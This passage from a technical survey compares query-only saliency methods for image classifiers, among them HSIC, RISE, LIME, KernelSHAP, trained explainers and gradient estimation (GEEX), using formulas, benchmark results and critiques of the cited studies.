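This equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly that happens, and Novello and colleagues set it to the median score. If each region is visible half the time, the general definition of HSIC reduces to

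$$\text{HSIC}_i = \tfrac14\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[l(y,y') \mid M_i = M'_i\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[l(y,y') \mid M_i \neq M'_i\big]\Big)$$

A region is important if two masked images tend to get more similar scores when both show it or both hide it than when only one shows it. For an irrelevant region, the average similarity of the scores is the same whether or not the images match there.

To estimate this from $N$ queries, the method fills one $N$ by $N$ table, $K$, with a 1 wherever two masks treat region $i$ alike and a 0 elsewhere, and a second table, $L$, with the similarities of the scores. Then

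$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

where multiplying by $H$ on both sides subtracts the row and column averages of $L$, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the result.

The comparison of methods below uses the toy classifier and masks that show each region half the time. HSIC values are comparable only within one map.

| Method | Cow: A | B | C | D | Sheep: A | B | C | D |
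|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sobol, total | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HSIC | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

In theory, HSIC needs far fewer queries than Sobol. To reach an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$, HSIC takes $N$ queries and Sobol takes $N(d+2)$, where $d$ is the number of regions. For a 7 by 7 grid, that is 51 times as many. This argument gives HSIC no advantage over RISE, which also uses each query for every region.

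Novello and colleagues used 764 queries for a fast version and 1,536 for a more accurate one. The fast version took about 1 second per picture on ResNet50, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol and 8.4 for RISE. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, both versions had better deletion scores than every other query-only method in the test. On ResNet50, the more accurate version scored 0.105, compared with 0.114 for RISE and 0.121 for Sobol.

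RISE was best on insertion, however, scoring 0.554 on ResNet50 against 0.481 for HSIC and 0.370 for Sobol. Novello and colleagues suspect that the shape of the maps explains this. HSIC maps have sharp peaks, which suits deletion because the score falls fastest when the most important spot disappears at once. RISE maps are more spread out, so insertion soon adds useful secondary details. If they are right, the methods' scores differ partly because their maps differ in sharpness, and neither score alone is enough to determine which method is more faithful.

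HSIC can also measure the joint effect of two regions, which is the dependence of the score on both together minus their two separate values. This needs no further queries. In a photograph of a puma, the joint effect of the left and right whiskers was 9.2, higher than the value of 8.2 for the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead. Novello and colleagues chose this picture as an illustration and say that many pictures have no significant joint effects.

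### How many masks are enough?

Fel and colleagues tested how quickly each method's map stabilizes as queries are added. They compared maps made with fewer queries to one made with 10,000 and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. On EfficientNet, Sobol reached 0.8 after 1,000 queries and 0.97 after 7,000, while RISE reached 0.65 and 0.73. Novello and colleagues ran a similar test with 13,000 queries and found that HSIC stabilized faster than both.

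The 0.73 is worrying because 7,000 masks is close to the number that Petsiuk and colleagues recommend for ResNet50. It also means that the 10,000-query RISE map was probably still noisy. But the measure may be too harsh, because it counts the order of unimportant background pixels, which people don't read from a heat map.

RISE is unreliable with few masks. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to weather-forecasting models and compared maps from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. This was a small check on nine variants of a few cases, and the right number of masks for an image classifier will differ. An assessor can do the same check on a single photograph by splitting the masks in half and comparing the map from each half.

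### Results on newer networks

HSIC was faster than RISE in a 2022 comparison in which it used fewer queries. *Less is More* (2025) gave both methods 500 queries per photograph and tested them on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network. ViT-L and Swin-L are transformers, and the last two networks use Mamba, a newer design.

| Network | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: HSIC | Insertion: RISE | Insertion: HSIC |
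|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.110 | 0.087 | 0.492 | 0.445 |
| ViT-L | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.618 | 0.525 |
| Swin-L | 0.334 | 0.359 | 0.566 | 0.553 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.201 | 0.207 | 0.535 | 0.487 |
| MambaVision | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.294 | 0.275 |

On deletion, HSIC kept its lead over RISE for the convolutional network, had almost no lead for ViT-L, and did worse than RISE for the other three models. RISE scored better on insertion for all five. So someone limited to a few hundred queries has no general reason to prefer HSIC to RISE, and RISE seems the better choice for most of the newer designs.

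Both did worse than the paper's own method, which searches for the best combination of regions, although that method used up to 1,660 queries. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also develop search methods, likewise rate random-mask methods as only moderately faithful in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks. RISE was among the most stable when the image changed slightly, and the most stable on two networks with an efficient form of attention. Occlusion maps changed two to five times as much as RISE maps. But the researchers fixed the random seed, which may have given the original image and its altered copies the same masks. If so, the test left out the variation between sets of masks, the main source of instability in RISE.

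In the same benchmark, occlusion had a better pointing-game score than RISE on seven of the eight networks, including 0.95 against 0.82 on ResNet-50. A random point would score about 0.61. RISE scored only 0.68 on two of the transformers, so the highest point in its maps was not much better than a random one at finding the object. The maps could be at fault, or the networks could be relying on the background.

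*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the cell size of the coarse mask grid also limits how much detail RISE can resolve, and that random masks may not match realistic tissue regions. It describes a version for transformers that hides the network's internal image tokens instead of pixels. This version localises better, but someone who can only submit images can't use it.

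Despite these weaknesses, researchers now use RISE as a reference for judging other explanation methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control because it works the same way on every network. If a white-box method's explanations are no more faithful than RISE's on a given network, access to the internals has not improved faithfulness there.

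*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses RISE maps as the ground truth for scoring where people click on an image. As a check, the paper looked up the RISE score at the highest point of each HSIC map. The median score was between 0.889 and 0.949, depending on the network, so the two methods usually agree about the most important place. When HSIC replaced RISE as the ground truth, the ranking of the six networks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.714, but with so few networks that could be chance ($p = 0.111$). Agreement between RISE and HSIC is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because both hide random parts of the image and would share any error that the hiding causes.

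## What do local linear models and Shapley values add, and how many queries do they need?

RISE gives each region the average score of the masks that show it, so the effects of the other regions add noise to that average. A linear model fitted to the same masks and scores estimates every region's effect at once, which removes much of the noise. LIME fits such a model around one image. KernelSHAP fits one whose coefficients are Shapley values, which add up to the difference between the scores of the full and empty images.

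### How LIME explains an image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image, it works like this:

1. Cut the image into $d$ regions of similar colour.
2. Make $N$ copies with random regions hidden, and ask the classifier for the target score of each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if more of the image is visible.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible.
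5. Highlight the regions with the largest positive coefficients.

If $z_{nj}$ is 1 when copy $n$ shows region $j$ and 0 when it hides it, and $y_n$ is the target score, step 4 chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi_n\Big(y_n - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{nj}\Big)^2 + \text{penalty}, \qquad \pi_n = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{v_n})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $v_n$ is the fraction of regions visible and $\nu$ is the kernel width. A small $\nu$ means that only copies close to the original count for much.

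In the original version of LIME, the penalty makes the model sparse. Lasso regression sets weak coefficients to zero until $K$ regions are left, and least squares then refits the coefficients of those regions. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the software by default uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, and usually displays the top five. It makes 1,000 queries on about 100 regions.

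Local linear methods fit a separate model for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of Google's Inception network for one photograph, which it scored 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, and the map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggests why the network scored the wrong guitar higher. One explanation took around 10 minutes in 2016.

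Models of this form can't explain some classifier behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues point out, for example, that hiding regions won't reveal that a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

### What the regression gains

In the toy classifier, D has no effect on the cow score, but comparing averages over 100 random masks estimates that effect only to within about ±0.11. A linear model fitted to the same masks reduces the margin to about ±0.06 because it accounts for the effects of A, B and C. The linear model needs about 3,500 masks to reach ±0.01, compared with about 12,000 for comparing averages.

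The remaining error comes from the 0.6 that the cow score gains only if A and B are both visible. No linear model can represent this, and the best one is off by 0.15 on every mask. Two runs of LIME on the same image can therefore differ, even though the classifier always gives the same answers, because each run draws different masks and the linear model's errors on them average out slightly differently. If the score were exactly linear, five suitable masks would determine all the coefficients and every run would agree.

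Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so the correct explanation was known. With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME found over 90% of those words. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the output. Occlusion misses both C and D in the sheep map for the same reason.

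### Regions, kernel width and replacement colour

The kernel width decides what LIME's coefficients mean. Here are the values for the toy classifier, using all 16 masks and no penalty:

| Kernel width | Cow: A and B | Cow: C | Cow: D | Sheep: C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Very wide | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

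A local linear model with a narrow kernel gives nearly the same map as occlusion and also fails on "sheep". Making the kernel very wide gives the Banzhaf values, which rank the regions in the same order as RISE.

With 100 regions, though, the default kernel does very little to make the fit local. The software hides each region with probability 1/2, so nearly every mask hides between 35 and 65 regions, and none is close to the original image. The weights then vary only from about 0.26 to 0.74, and the result is close to that of a very wide kernel. A much narrower kernel would let the few masks that hide the fewest regions dominate the fit, which wastes most of the queries. In Ribeiro and colleagues' original description, the number of visible regions is also random, which produces some masks close to the image.

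How we cut the image matters at least as much. Suppose we split A into two halves, and the cow score gains the 0.6 only when both halves and B are present. With a very wide kernel, each half and B get 0.15, while C keeps its 0.2. C moves from third place to first, although the classifier and the image are the same.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved a general version for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape falls across $p$ regions, each region gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. A shape split across four regions therefore gets about 0.125 per region, or 0.5 in total, compared with 1 for a shape within a single region. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit agreed with this.

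By default, LIME divides images with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise can greatly change the sizes of the resulting regions, and therefore the areas LIME marks. It also describes poor divisions when one object partly covers another. To address these problems, it lets a person draw the important regions. This helps if the person knows what to ask about, but it may miss evidence that nobody expected.

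*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that, on images of malaria and of tobacco plants, other superpixel algorithms generally marked fewer irrelevant areas than quickshift. The best algorithm for malaria cut the image into small, even pieces, but according to the study it would probably do worse on large, uneven features. An area that looks irrelevant to a biologist may still have influenced the classifier, so marking fewer of these areas doesn't necessarily make an explanation more faithful to the classifier.

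By default, LIME hides a region by filling it with the region's average colour. This changes almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, so the sky would get a coefficient near zero even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to an image, we start with every region hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the class score at the moment it appears. In symbols, if $v(S)$ is the target score when only the regions in $S$ are visible,

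$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ regions. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

In the toy classifier, A adds 0.6 to the cow score only if B is already visible, which happens in half of all orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.3. C always adds 0.2. For the sheep score, C adds 0.7 only if it appears before D, so its Shapley value is 0.35.

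| Method | Cow: A | B | C | D | Sum | Sheep: A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.85 |
| Shapley | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The cow score is 0.9 for the full image and 0.1 for the empty one, and the Shapley values add up to exactly the difference, 0.8. For "sheep" they add up to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Occlusion counts the joint effect of A and B twice and misses the joint effect of C and D. RISE is not designed to produce values that add up to the difference.

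The Shapley values here equal LIME's coefficients with a very wide kernel, but only because no effect in the toy classifier involves more than two regions. When we split A in half, three regions had to be visible together to produce the 0.6. LIME gave them 0.15 each, which left part of the 0.6 unassigned. Shapley values would give them 0.2 each, and C would then tie for first, so Shapley values also depend on how we cut the image.

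Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties. The values add up to the score (local accuracy). A region missing from the input gets zero. If the classifier changes so that a region adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other regions are present, that region's value does not fall (consistency).

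Checking that the values add up to the total is weak on its own, since a map that gave D all 0.8 would pass. The total also depends on what replaces a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three choices: a fixed baseline, replacements drawn from other images, and replacements that fit the visible part of this image. The last two agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring regions of a photograph are not.

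### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the score of every possible mask. That is 16 queries for the toy classifier, but about $10^{59}$ for a 14 by 14 grid. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression has the same solution, so a sample of masks can approximate it. KernelSHAP minimises

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\Big(v(z) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j}\phi_j z_j\Big)^2, \qquad w(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

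while requiring that the values $\phi_j$ add up to the full image's score minus the empty image's. Here $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. With four regions, a mask that shows one or three has weight 0.25, and a mask that shows two has 0.125.

Kernel SHAP differs from LIME only in the penalty, the required total and the weights given to the masks. With 100 regions, the masks that show a single region together have 25 times the weight of those that show 50, and so do the masks that hide a single region. These weights remove the arbitrary kernel width, but they also put half of the total weight on mostly hidden images, where a classifier trained on whole photographs may behave oddly.

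Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, compared sampling methods on tables of census, bankruptcy and news data with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries to match the accuracy of the network they had trained to estimate Shapley values. When each mask was paired with its opposite, it needed 250 to 1,000. Revealing features in random orders, with each order paired in a similar way, took 200 to 500. These numbers don't transfer directly to images, where nobody can compute the exact Shapley values to compare with.

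### Reporting the sampling error

LIME can produce inconsistent maps when it uses few masks. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran it three times on the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and got three noticeably different maps. Each run used 100 masks, about as many as a 20-second limit allowed. Kendall's W is one measure of how well the rankings from repeated runs agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

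Theory is little help in choosing the number of masks. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the sample grows, but the sample size that guarantees this increases with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$. For $d = 100$ regions and the default kernel width $\nu$, that factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{41}$. A sample that large is sufficient but not necessary, and they acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow.

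An interval estimated from the run itself is more useful. BayLIME replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior guess $\mu_0$ for each coefficient and updates it with the queries. In the simplest case, with a single region and equal weights $w$, the result is

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{\lambda+m}\,\hat\beta, \qquad m = \frac{\alpha w N}{2}$$

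where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the queries alone, $\lambda$ is the confidence in the prior and $\alpha$ is the precision of the scores around the linear model. With $\lambda = 50$ and $m = 150$, the answer is one quarter prior and three quarters data. Its variance is $1/(\lambda+m)$, which gives an interval for each region.

An assessor can also use these intervals as a stopping rule, querying until the top region's lead over the next one is larger than its margin of error. A linear fit needs about 70 masks to separate A from C in the toy cow map. The assessor should still set a maximum number of queries in advance, because querying would otherwise never stop if two regions were equally important.

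The prior can come from explanations of similar images, from other explanation methods or from tests of the classifier. If it comes from Grad-CAM, the method no longer uses queries alone. A strong prior also makes repeated runs agree because they all start from the same guess, even if that guess is wrong.

### Masked queries as a noisy channel

Could a cleverer method avoid these errors without more queries? Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, look for a limit that applies to every method. They treat the unknown explanation as a message, each mask as one use of a noisy communication line, and the explainer as the receiver who decodes the message. Their model for query $t$ is

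$$Y_t = Z_t^\top \Phi + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Z_t$ is the mask, $\Phi$ holds the regions' true effects, and $\varepsilon_t$ combines random noise with everything the linear model gets wrong.

Suppose only $k$ of the $d$ regions matter and the explainer has to find out which. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possibilities, so the answer contains $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. If a query can deliver at most $C$ bits, the number of queries $T$ must satisfy

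$$T > \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k} \approx \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

Finding 5 important regions among 100 takes 26.2 bits, so at one bit per query it needs at least 27 queries. With 200 regions the minimum rises only to 32. But if every region may matter and the explainer wants each effect to a precision $\delta$ within a range $B$, the requirement becomes

$$T > \frac{d}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta}$$

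With $B/\delta = 16$, 100 regions require 400 queries and 200 regions require 800. This growth is a reason to use sparse regression when only a few regions matter.

In a simulation with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to succeed at a number of queries close to the theoretical limit. Lasso, which resembles LIME's sparse fit, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which resembles KernelSHAP's fit, needed the most. So some of the error users see comes from the regression rather than from a lack of information. Exhaustive search is impractical, however, when the number of features $d$ is large.

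Their image experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial classifier that summed the brightness of the face and added random noise. With 300 queries, ridge regression recovered the face well when the image was divided into far fewer than 150 regions. The map got worse as the number of regions approached 150 and broke down as it neared 300. With 800 queries, the method worked for about 60 regions but failed for 10,000 individual pixels.

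Karakaya and Ercetin seem to overstate the result when they take the collapse as confirmation that finer explanations become impossible for any method. With $k$ fixed, going from 150 to 300 regions adds only about $k$ bits. Cutting the face more finely also raises $k$, but a simpler cause is that ridge regression was used to estimate nearly 300 unknowns from 300 equations. A different method might have done better.

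$C$ is also hard to know for a real classifier. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the minimum of 27 queries holds for an interface that reveals only whether the target class won. An exact score can carry many more bits. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the linear model's errors as Gaussian noise, which by their own account underestimates the capacity $C$. This makes the required number of queries look too high.

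They also tested what happens when regions interact, as A and B do, and there are fewer queries than regions. Reducing random noise eventually brought the error rate close to zero, but with strong interactions, both regressions kept making errors even without noise.

They advise choosing the number of queries, the number of regions and the sparsity together, and treating unstable maps as a sign of asking for too much detail. Judging by the astronaut test, an ordinary regression needs at least two queries per region, and preferably many more. LIME's default of 1,000 queries easily meets this minimum for about 100 regions, but 100 queries would not.

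### Explainers trained in advance

A network can also learn to produce the map directly. Explaining a new image then takes a single pass and no masked queries, but only some ways of training the network work without access to the classifier's gradients.

| Explainer | Does training send gradients through the classifier? | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | No | Images and the classifier's probabilities for them |
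| Dabkowski and Gal | Yes | Labelled images and a differentiable classifier |
| Stalder and colleagues | Yes | The classifier's own training images and labels, and a differentiable classifier |

**FastSHAP** trains an explainer network to minimise KernelSHAP's squared error over many images, masks and classes. The classifier's scores enter this error as plain numbers, so gradients only have to pass through the explainer. Training and using the explainer therefore require no more than query access to the classifier.

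In the image experiments, most of those numbers came from a second network, the surrogate, rather than from the classifier. Jethani and colleagues first trained the surrogate to predict, from a masked image, the probabilities that the classifier gave to the full one. In principle, this training requires one classifier query per training image, or 9,469 for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

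However, the surrogate learns to predict the classifier's answer from the visible regions, and the regions that help it do so may differ from those the classifier uses. If trains always appear on tracks, the surrogate can predict "train" from the tracks alone, so the tracks can get credit even if the classifier doesn't use them.

On one graphics card, FastSHAP explained 1,000 Imagenette photographs in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes. FastSHAP also needed 146 minutes of training, so it saved time overall only when there were more than about 134 photographs to explain. On CIFAR-10, that threshold was about 1,500 images.

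When Jethani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked regions of Imagenette photographs, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.51 for FastSHAP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.68 for KernelSHAP. They measured accuracy with another network trained on masked images rather than with the classifier itself, which may favour methods that rely on a similar surrogate. They also dropped the adjustment that makes the values add up to the required total. An assessor could restore it by spreading any difference from that total evenly over the regions.

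**Mask-producing networks.** *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) trains a network to draw a small, smooth mask. The target class should keep a high probability when only the masked area is visible, and lose it when that area is removed. Training requires gradients through the classifier, because improving the mask depends on how the probability changes with each pixel. After training, the network processes more than a hundred images per second without the classifier.

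At first, the masking model marked the main object whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a false class 30% of the time during training and rewarding an empty mask in those cases.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, produce a separate mask for every class in one pass. They keep the classifier's weights frozen but still backpropagate through it. On photographs containing cats, the average probability of "cat" was 60.6% when only the area in the cat mask was visible and 6.3% when only the area in the dog mask was. For RISE, the figures were 49.6% and 41.9%. The comparison may disadvantage RISE, because they thresholded every map at the same fixed levels and RISE gives even irrelevant regions a substantial value.

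Stalder and colleagues train their network on the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions, so it may mark the cat in a picture even when something else led the classifier to its answer. They also assume that the classifier does very well on its training images, which is awkward for a safety assessor, who mostly wants to understand mistakes.

The classifier's operator could train either kind of mask network privately and release it, much like releasing finished Grad-CAM maps. An outsider without gradients could only train one on a copy of the classifier, and would then be explaining the copy.

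A trained explainer returns the same map every time, even for an unusual image on which it is badly wrong, so repeating a run does not reveal its errors. LIME's maps vary from run to run when there are too few masks, so the user can at least notice the problem by repeating the run. An assessor who uses a trained explainer should still use some queries to hide the regions it ranks highest and check that the class score falls.

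## Can gradients be estimated from queries alone?

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP hide whole regions, so their maps are coarse. A gradient map scores every pixel, and an explainer can approximate this map from class scores alone. Changing one input value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for an image of common size. The methods below instead change every pixel at once by random amounts, and repeat this many times to work out which pixels affect the score.

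### Averaging random changes

The function $f(a, b) = 3a - b$ has the gradient (3, −1). Suppose an explainer can query the function but has no access to its formula. It moves the input in the direction (1, 1), and the score rises by 2. The rise doesn't show how much a and b each contributed, so the explainer multiplies the whole direction by it and records 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). Moving in the direction (1, −1) raises the score by 4, which gives 4 × (1, −1) = (4, −4). The average of the two records is (3, −1), the true gradient.

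Neither record is close to the gradient on its own, but averaging them cancels the errors exactly because the two directions are perpendicular. With random directions, the errors may not fully cancel. For example, the records from two draws of (1, 1) and one of (1, −1) would average to (2.67, 0), making $b$ seem irrelevant.

For an image $x$, the random change is usually Gaussian noise $\sigma u$, where every entry of $u$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The average score of the noisy copies is

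$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma u)\big] = \int f(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)\,dz$$

where $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the bell curve centred on $x$. The image $x$ now appears only in the bell curve, whose formula we know, so we can differentiate $J$ without differentiating the classifier. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $x$ is $(z - x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$, and therefore

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma u)\,u\big]$$

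Each noisy copy needs one query. The explainer multiplies its score by the noise that produced it and averages the results.

This works badly as it stands. If a classifier gives every noisy copy a score of 0.9, the correct map is blank, but with $\sigma = 0.3$ each query contributes $3u$, which is pure noise. After 5,000 queries, the values would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Mirrored sampling removes this error by querying both $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$:

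$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

The part of the score that both copies share now cancels within each pair, and the map for the flat classifier is exactly zero.

### The gradient of a smoothed classifier

The estimate converges to the gradient of $J$, a smoothed version of the classifier, not of the classifier itself. SmoothGrad averages real gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Sarpong and Commey note that this average is exactly the gradient of the smoothed model, provided it keeps the plus and minus signs. So with the same $\sigma$ and enough queries, someone who can only query the classifier would get the same map as someone using SmoothGrad with full access.

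The one exception is a score that jumps at a threshold, where the query estimate is more informative than the real gradient. Suppose a score is 1 when a pixel is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At a pixel value of 0.8, the real gradient is zero. It is also zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives zero. But some noisy copies fall below 0.5 and score 0, so with $\sigma = 0.3$ the query estimate converges to about 0.81. Estimated gradients can therefore explain decision trees and pipelines with hard thresholds.

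The choice of $\sigma$ is a compromise. With a large $\sigma$, the estimate reflects the classifier's behaviour on images that may look nothing like the original. Very small noise may change the score too little for the change to appear in the output. For example, if a service rounds probabilities to two decimals, a change of 0.004 can be lost.

### GEEX and the trouble with large images

Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX, applies this estimator with mirrored noise and 5,000 queries per image. It works well on small pictures. Cai and Wunder found that, for a Fashion-MNIST picture of trousers, both GEEX and the white-box methods highlighted the gap between the legs, which distinguishes trousers from a dress. RISE did not highlight the gap because its maps are too coarse.

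One of three reported problems with large images is that adding independent noise to every pixel creates unnatural contrasts between neighbouring pixels. The classifier's responses to these contrasts add noise to the explanation map.

The number of samples is another. For a linear function of $d$ inputs and $n$ mirrored pairs, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is roughly

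$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n + d}}$$

With 2,500 pairs, that value is 0.87 for a 784-pixel image of a digit but only 0.10 for a 299-by-299 colour picture. Reaching 0.87 on the larger picture would take about 1.7 million queries, several times more than changing one input at a time. This formula suggests that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the size of the input, not exponentially as Cai and Wunder write.

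Finally, the differences in score can vanish. Noise on individual pixels rarely hides an object completely, and a robust classifier may still recognise it in every noisy copy. If all the scores are identical, mirrored sampling returns a blank map however many queries the explainer makes. In Cai and Wunder's examples, the maps were especially noisy when the object filled much of the picture.

Their remedy is the coarser noise described earlier, which they took from RISE. Because neighbouring pixels change together, this noise can hide a whole feature at once. The 80 by 80 grid also reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 19,200. The same formula then gives a similarity of about 0.34, though to a blurred version of the gradient. RISE estimates only 49 cells, which helps explain why it needs only a few thousand queries.

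### A loss without a target class

The first version of GEEX recommended explaining the cross-entropy loss described earlier instead of a logit. For $k$ classes with softmax probabilities $P_c$ and logits $S_c$, the gradient of this loss is

$$\sum_{c} \Big(P_c - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\,\nabla S_c$$

The formula has no target class. If the classifier is almost certain of "dog", the result is close to the gradient of the dog logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, so the map looks like an explanation of "dog". But if the classifier is split evenly between "dog" and "cat", the map covers the evidence for both, and the user can't get a map for "cat" alone.

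Cai and Wunder dropped the loss in the version they published in 2024 and explained a single number, such as the classifier's confidence in one class.

### Integrating estimates along a path

The estimated gradient for a pixel can be close to zero where the classifier's score is flat, even if the score depends heavily on that pixel. Cai and Wunder therefore combine their estimator with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the image.

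The first version estimated a separate gradient at each of several points on the path. The published version spreads single queries along the whole path instead. Each query picks a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image at that position:

$$\xi = (x - x') \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_i(x - x') + \varepsilon_i\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2}$$

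This removes the need to decide how many queries each point should get, and queries near one point also help estimate the gradients at nearby points. With enough queries, the values add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score.

(The published version also renames the methods. "GEEX" now means the path method, and the plain estimator is called "GE".)

Cai and Wunder tested these methods on an Inception network trained on ImageNet. They removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the fraction of the original score lost, so a higher average is better. The first version of the paper set removed pixels to zero, and the published version tried replacing them with values from a blurred copy of the image and with random values.

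| Method | First version, zeros | Published, blurred copy | Published, random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (white-box) | 0.946 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.949 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| Plain estimate | 0.903 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Plain estimate, coarse noise | 0.945 | not tested | not tested |
| Path estimate | 0.921 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.888 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
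| LIME | 0.868 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | 0.838 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

In the first version, coarse noise made the plain estimate do almost as well as the white-box methods. The path method did worse than the plain estimate because it multiplies each estimate by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which amplifies the noise in some pixels. The plain estimate achieved 58% of Integrated Gradients' gain over random order, while RISE achieved 45% and LIME 27%.

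In the published results, SmoothGrad fell from a near tie with Integrated Gradients to below random order when the blurred copy replaced the pixels, and the plain estimate fell too. Cai and Wunder attribute this to flat parts of the classifier's score. The test probably also contributed, because both path methods used the blurred copy as their baseline. They therefore give low values to pixels that blurring barely changes, and removing those pixels has little effect in this test. With random replacement values, SmoothGrad beat random order again, but the plain estimate still did not. SmoothGrad and the plain estimate both aim to approximate a smoothed gradient, so sampling noise is a likely reason for the remaining gap between them.

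The path estimate beat RISE and LIME in all three columns, which is the best evidence for GEEX on large images. It did worse than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, but the gap narrowed with more queries. On the two sets of small grayscale images, it slightly beat Integrated Gradients in the published tests.

### Forward learning

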